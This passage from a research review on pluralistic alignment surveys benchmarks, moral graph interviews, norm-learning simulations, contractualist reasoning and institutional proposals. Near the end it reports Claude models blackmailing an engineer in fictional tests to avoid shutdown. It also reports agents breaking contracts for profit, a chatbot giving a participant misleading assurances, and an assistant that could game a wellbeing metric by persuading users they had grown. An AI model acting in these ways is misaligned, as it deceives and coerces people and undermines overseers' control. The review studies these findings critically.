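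The tuned models also produced more varied outputs. The researchers sampled 100 outputs from each model on each of 22 tasks with many valid answers. Given only a description, the tuned Gemma produced about 40 different valid outputs, compared with 5 or 6 for the standard post-trained version. However, tuned models do worse than standard ones on general capability tests and often ignore precise instructions such as a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the best chat performance and a faithful spread of answers may fundamentally conflict, in which case developers would need a separate model for each.

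It is less clear how far such training generalises. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on about 1,000 American opinion questions. On questions the model hadn't seen, Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to make two distributions of answers match. Training on one topic also helped with others, especially related ones, such as politics and trust in institutions.

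Training on opinion questions had the side effect of lowering the model's scores on a general knowledge test. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised them, but the model then left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without the punchline. A model this small may be unusually easy to damage, so larger models may not have the same side effects, but the result is a reason to check them.

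A model that matches overall opinion can also make serious errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% support overall, but it misrepresents both groups.

### Do people feel represented?

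Overton pluralism is the least studied of the three kinds. Wu and Bodhwani's survey covers 70 works up to October 2026 and finds 29 that state both a pluralistic aim and the people whose views count. Only four of those deal with Overton pluralism.

One of the four is OvertonBench, the benchmark Poole-Dayan and colleagues built from their survey. They recruited 1,208 people in the US and used 60 questions, 15 of them political. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their view, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people by their votes. A viewpoint counts as covered if its group gives the model's answer an average rating of at least 4, and a model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers.

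Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. On gun control, seven of the models covered none of the six viewpoints, and o4-mini covered two. Mentioning a viewpoint may not be enough to cover it, because the people who hold it have to feel that the answer represents them.

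These scores are less precise than they look because the groups were small. About 60 people answered each question, and the political questions produced 9.6 groups on average, or about six people per group. The 5% with a mixed view on guns were about three people, so a single low rating could decide whether a model had covered them. Small groups can't explain the large gap between the models and a perfect score, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

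To test new models without a new survey, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings at a time and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores they list gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked second to last in the human ratings and first in Gemini's predictions. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The predicted scores for three later models, 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, are therefore not a sound basis for ranking them.

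Training can raise Overton pluralism too. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching as many views as possible from a reference list, and gave a smaller reward for keeping the views distinct. Without the second reward, the models' answers kept getting longer, which raised coverage without adding different views.

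On the researchers' own test, 78% of answers from their trained 8-billion-parameter model matched the reference views closely enough to pass, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4 when it was asked for multiple perspectives. On an adjusted version of OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 0.44 to 0.43. Training did help the small model, which had scored 0.34 there with prompting alone, but most of its lead over GPT-5.4 on the first test seems to come from learning to score well on that test. The reference views were also generated by a language model, and people only reviewed them. GPT-5.4 is the newest frontier model in these experiments, and stronger models have since replaced it.

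### Steering towards a group, and keeping raters' disagreements

Examples seem to work better than labels for steerable pluralism. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) asked models to predict the most common answer in a given country or political group. They had a base model guess the group's answers to other questions, searched for the set of guesses that best predicted one another, and put these guesses in the prompt as examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, this gave 71.7% accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey results.

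Examples that were equally accurate but less consistent with each other gave results about eight percentage points lower. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan but not significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and they got worse for Brazil. In the US, they improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, perhaps because Independents have less of a shared position. The accuracy measure can't detect stereotyping, since a model that gave every Jordanian the most common Jordanian answer would score 100%.

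Another option is to keep disagreement in the training data. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. When models were trained on these ratings, preserving the disagreements reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a yes-or-no rating.

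One likely explanation is that a majority vote discards the objections of the minority who notice a problem, as with the slurs that most labellers miss. Even developers who only want a safer model therefore have a practical reason to use pluralistic data. Lower toxicity doesn't show that the models represented more views, because a model can also become less toxic by saying less.

### Objections to pluralism as a goal

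Pluralistic models should still exclude false answers, and the Roadmap's definition of a reasonable answer doesn't fully ensure this. An answer can count as reasonable just because large parts of a population agree with it, even if it's false. One of the controversial questions Lake and colleagues used is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. A model that presents both sides counts as more pluralistic than one that answers no, but it's hard to see that as an improvement. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing questions that facts can't settle. That works for a benchmark, but users' questions can mix facts and values.

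Setting a moral floor raises a similar problem. A model that perfectly matched a population would express hateful views as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could first rule out unreasonable answers, and their definitions allow for safety restrictions. This is sensible, but someone must first decide which answers are unreasonable, and the people who disagree with that decision are the ones it excludes. Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to check what share of a model's views real people support, which would detect invented views but not hateful ones that people actually hold.

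Another objection is that this research treats values as lists of opinions. Someone who agrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could point out that the 61% figure for stricter gun laws doesn't show who would bear the consequences or what compromise the two sides would accept. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that it's a mistake to treat a professional role as just another demographic group, because what a person says in that role may reflect the duties of the job and not a stable personal preference.

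OvertonBench partly addresses this. It groups people by their votes on one another's statements. Participants approved of 85% of statements from their own group but only 49% from others, so the groups capture more than party labels. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* also avoids fixing the groups or opinions in advance, by estimating the range of views directly from people's open-ended answers. Neither method describes how the groups depend on each other. That hardly matters when informing a user about gun control, but a legislature, or an AI agent acting for several people, can't decide what to do from a list of six views.

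A model can also offer many views and still defer to each user's beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form answers into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model covers. Coverage falls when the user reveals what they believe. OvertonBench can't detect this, because everyone rates the same answer to a neutral question. A model could score well on it and still give a gun-rights supporter mostly arguments for gun rights.

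A steerable model adapts to a perspective when the user asks it to, but a model that adapts unasked might look steerable too. Researchers could test for the difference by giving a model the same question on its own, with a statement of the user's belief, and with a request to argue from that belief. Only the request should narrow the range of views in the answer.

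## Studies of norms and values: interviews, simulations and institutions

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used interviews to try to find out what people think matters when advising someone who is considering an abortion. They call their method moral graph elicitation. An AI system that gives such advice needs this information in addition to whether people oppose abortion, which an opinion survey can record.

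The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do, one from a parent who wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how ChatGPT should answer.

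### From a slogan to a value card

Klingefjord and colleagues use "value" narrowly, to mean a set of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, as long as the person sees attending to them as part of living well and not merely as a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, looking for a place where the two of you can talk intimately is a value, but checking that it's open isn't, because that is only a means to having dinner there.

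One participant answered the abortion question with "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it", and added that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, the participant recalled a pregnancy scare in college. They said they would have had an abortion then, despite being a Christian, but that their faith had since matured. They now thought more about other people's feelings and the full outcome of their actions, and looked to the Bible for guidance.

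The chatbot turned this into a value card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and left it unchanged. After a second such assurance, the participant accepted the card, but still "only with fellow Christians". The assurances were misleading, because the study aimed to build one shared target for training a model.

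Next, to compare two values, GPT-4 writes a short story about a fictional person who moves from one to the other, and participants judge whether that person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the moral graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context it applies to. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. "Religious Adherence" was in a branch about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". That value directs ChatGPT towards the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience.

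Klingefjord and colleagues choose the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. They hope this brings out expertise that a simple vote would miss. Their example is "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had an abortion or considered one. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

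The interviews are meant to find the values beneath ideological slogans. In this case, the card left out something important. The participant believed that an abortion would kill a baby, and the card could have listed the baby's life as something to attend to. Some of the agreement the method finds on divisive questions may come from leaving out what people disagree about.

### What the approval figures measure

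Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other people had judged a different value wiser than theirs. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. On every question that Klingefjord and colleagues compared, their method scored higher than two deliberations on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's statements.

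The paper describes its 89% figure in two different ways. In the main results, it is the share of participants who, when shown their value beside two neighbouring ones, agreed that its position was fair. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The second is a much stronger claim, since someone can think their value's position is fair and still prefer it to the winner.

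The stories are another weak point. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally persuasive stories for the reverse change and seeing whether participants approve of those too.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards generalise. Participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it could equally mean that many of the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework. That would undercut the claim that the cards are more precise than a written list of principles.

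These figures don't show that a model trained on the graph would behave better. People can think a procedure is fair and still dislike its result. The 2024 paper left training for future work, and its sample conversation comes from GPT-4 with relevant cards added to the prompt. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet know whether users would prefer a model trained on a moral graph.

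### Learning norms by watching

Interviews work for values that people can put into words, but many norms go unstated, and a newcomer has to learn them by watching. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman gives the example of a robot on its first visit to a German sauna. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn norms this way.

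The framework, called norm-augmented Markov games, extends Markov games, which model several agents whose actions change a shared world. It adds a set of possible norms, each of which an agent can believe in to some degree. In the simulation, agents collect apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that forbids taking apples from someone else's territory and one that requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. A fourth agent starts out believing in none of these and has to consider 68 possible norms.

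The learner assumes that the others want apples but also follow shared rules. When an agent walks past apples on a neighbour's land, its desire for apples explains this badly and a norm explains it well. The learner updates its belief in each norm by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{norm})\,P(\text{norm})}{P(\text{action})}$$

Suppose the learner starts out 10% confident that the territory norm exists, and that an agent would pass up the apples 90% of the time if the norm exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After seeing an agent pass up the apples once, the learner is 33% confident. After seeing it four times, the learner is 98% confident, above the 95% at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned.

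The learner picked up most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers often failed to catch up with their cleaner in time, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed. When agents followed the norms, they collected more apples in total and far fewer fields went barren.

But the learner also inferred many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had inferred were real. Since there were five real norms, it had inferred about 13, of which about four were right. Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones. Others were mistakes, such as a ban on moving while the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody had moved in those conditions because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

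Agents passed prohibitions on to new generations even when they lived for only 50 steps. Obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because agents kept reconsidering which norms to follow and abandoned duties halfway through. In another experiment, three agents started with no norms and converged on a shared set, but many of those norms served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this is because the agents had a built-in motive to obey any norm they believed in.

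The simulation shows that the idea works in a small world where the learner sees everything and has a reasonably accurate model of the other agents. It also illustrates the earlier objection that a system that learns norms from behaviour can learn useless ones as readily as good ones.

### Simulating an agreement

A contractualist would test such norms by asking whether the people affected would agree to them. Consulting everyone is slow, so Levine and colleagues propose resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system would approximate the agreement, putting in more effort when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone near a New Year's Eve party has been invited and is happy for it to go on late. A system that simply applied the rule would shut the party down. With more computation, it could simulate a negotiation between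 the neighbours, which would let the party continue.

Levine and colleagues offer one way to formalise the choice of method:

$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here *m* is a method, such as following a rule or simulating a bargain, and *x*ₘ is the arrangement it leads to. Each Δ*u*ᵢ is one person's gain compared with having no agreement, and *C* is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. For example, gains of 4 and 4 give 16, while gains of 9 and 1 give 9, even though their total is larger.

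Multiplying utilities also avoids the need to compare one person's utility with another's, because doubling the units on one person's scale doubles every product and leaves the ranking of arrangements the same. But subtracting a cost makes the ranking depend on the units again. Suppose a rule gives a product of 12 at a cost of 1, and a simulated bargain gives 16 at a cost of 6. The rule scores higher, by 11 to 10. If one person's units double, the bargain scores higher, by 26 to 23, although nothing about the people has changed. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one option, and say that much of their account would work without comparing utilities.

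They tested the idea by prompting four models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, an agent needs a protected file on a shared drive and can't reach the collaborator who owns it. Following the rule and simulating a bargain lead to the same answer in the easy half, while in the hard half breaking the rule would benefit everyone.

Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but produced the most text. Models told to choose between these methods were in between in both accuracy and computation.

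The experiment shows that prompts can make models trade effort for accuracy. It doesn't show that simulated bargains give morally better answers, because Levine and colleagues used the contractualist solution to set the correct answers, and a model told to reason that way should score well. A simulated bargain can also miss the real person's objections. The protected file's owner, for example, might have had a reason for locking it that the agent couldn't imagine.

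An agreement is also worth little if agents don't keep it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), with Zhi-Xuan and others, tested whether language-model agents keep theirs. The agents negotiated a catering contract in ordinary English, then carried it out over several simulated weeks with changing prices and spoiled food. Even when the other party cooperated, the agents broke their contracts for extra profit in 16% to 90% of runs. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help. Telling the agents not to break them, or describing institutional incentives against it, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned substantially less.

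### Full-stack alignment

Edelman and colleagues combine this work in a programme they call full-stack alignment, which aims to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. They think preferences and plain text are both too thin for this.

Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Edelman and colleagues object that a preference ranking doesn't show the reasons behind it. Economists have tried to fix this by counting only informed preferences, or by excluding choices made under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what counts as informed or addicted already requires a judgement about what is good for people, which preferences can't supply. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to avoid such judgements, but a preferentist willing to make a few of them can still use preferences for the rest.

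One example offered against stating values in plain text is a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the concepts. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity, so the system may interpret it differently each time.

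A thick model of value would restrict what counts as a value or norm, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

- **Limit the topic or format.** A value has to be part of living well, and not just a means to something else. Value cards use this restriction.
- **Tie it to practice.** A rule is a norm only if a community actually accepts or follows it, as in the apple simulation.
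- **Check that it does its job.** A norm might have to help people with different interests live together, or be one they could justify to each other. This is the contractualist approach.
- **Require improvement.** A new value has to fix a fault in an old one or reconcile two that conflict. Respect for the person you're talking to, for example, can explain when to put honesty before tact. The arrows in a moral graph record judgements of this kind.

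These restrictions are supposed to leave open which values people should hold. On the podcast, the host asked how to keep the designer's own values out of them. Edelman suggested checking that the format can express things that clearly are values and can't express things that clearly aren't. That would catch gross errors, but it helps less with a statement like "abortion is murder", because people disagree about whether it is a slogan or a moral conviction.

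### Paying companies by results

The most concrete institutional proposal is a market intermediary that negotiates with companies on behalf of many consumers and pays the companies according to how much those consumers benefit. Edelman's example is a group of 10,000 people who use Claude for learning or personal growth. The intermediary would offer to pay Anthropic, which makes Claude, more than the normal price if the users do well and less if they don't. A third party would assess the results.

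Suppose 10,000 users each normally pay $20 a month, for a total of $200,000. The intermediary might instead pay the company $30 for each user who benefits and $10 for each one who doesn't. The company would then get $240,000 if 70% benefit and $160,000 if 30% do. This gives the company a reason to care whether people learn anything, and the group is large enough to bargain with it.

This arrangement depends on a reliable assessment. Some users would have improved anyway, so the assessor needs a comparison group to know what the company contributed. The company could also seek out customers who are already likely to do well. And if the assessor relies on users' own reports, an assistant could increase the company's payment by persuading them that they have grown. Wellbeing would then become another metric to game, which is the problem the intermediary is meant to solve.

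Edelman and colleagues list measurement, manipulation and risk-sharing as open questions. When the podcast host raised the danger of agents lying to each other, Edelman answered that many others already work on trust and verification. This division of research is reasonable, but the intermediary can't work until somebody solves the problem of agents lying.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) independently reaches a similar view of institutions. He traces misalignment to three sources: badly specified objectives, unequal information, and conflict over whose interests count. Fixing one doesn't guarantee improvement in the others. The intermediary would give companies a better objective, but it needs good information to work, and it represents only the people who have joined. LaCroix concludes that alignment is an ongoing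 problem of governance, in which affected people need ways to contest decisions. His argument is conceptual, so it supports the programme's diagnosis but doesn't test its remedies.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The intermediary was still a proposal when Edelman described it on the podcast. The Meaning Alignment Institute said in its launch announcement that it was just getting started.

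### Evidence from outside the programme

Two studies from 2026 bear on these ideas, although nobody designed them to test moral graphs, simulated bargains or thick models of value.

The objection to plain text is the easiest to compare with practice, because Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution. Edelman complained on the podcast that the constitution relied on undefined words such as "helpful" and "harmless". That criticism fits the version published in January 2026 less well. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic wants, and *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wants to teach the model how to think as well as what to do.

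There is some evidence that this helps. Anthropic had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix this in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, though they were unrelated to the test scenarios. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

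These results support the idea that a system generalises better when it learns reasons. They also count against the claim that this requires a formal structure, since ordinary text was enough here. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare that text with anything like a moral graph, so a formal structure might still help.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether models follow an organisation's norms when a prompt spells them out. From 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, they estimated how heavily the court weighed each of 45 features of a case. They did the same for ten language models deciding the same cases. A score of 1 means a model weighs the features just as the court does, and 0 means its weights are unrelated to the court's. The models scored from −0.21 to 0.84. Once the prompt described the court's weights, the lowest-scoring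 model, GPT-5.4-nano, gained 0.91, while the scores of models that already matched the court hardly changed.

The same approach mostly failed on old German credit decisions, where none of the five models tested scored above 0.21, partly because the models gave sex and foreign-worker status less weight than the lenders had. Matching the lenders more closely would have meant more discrimination, and an agent that learned its norms by observing them would also have learned to discriminate.
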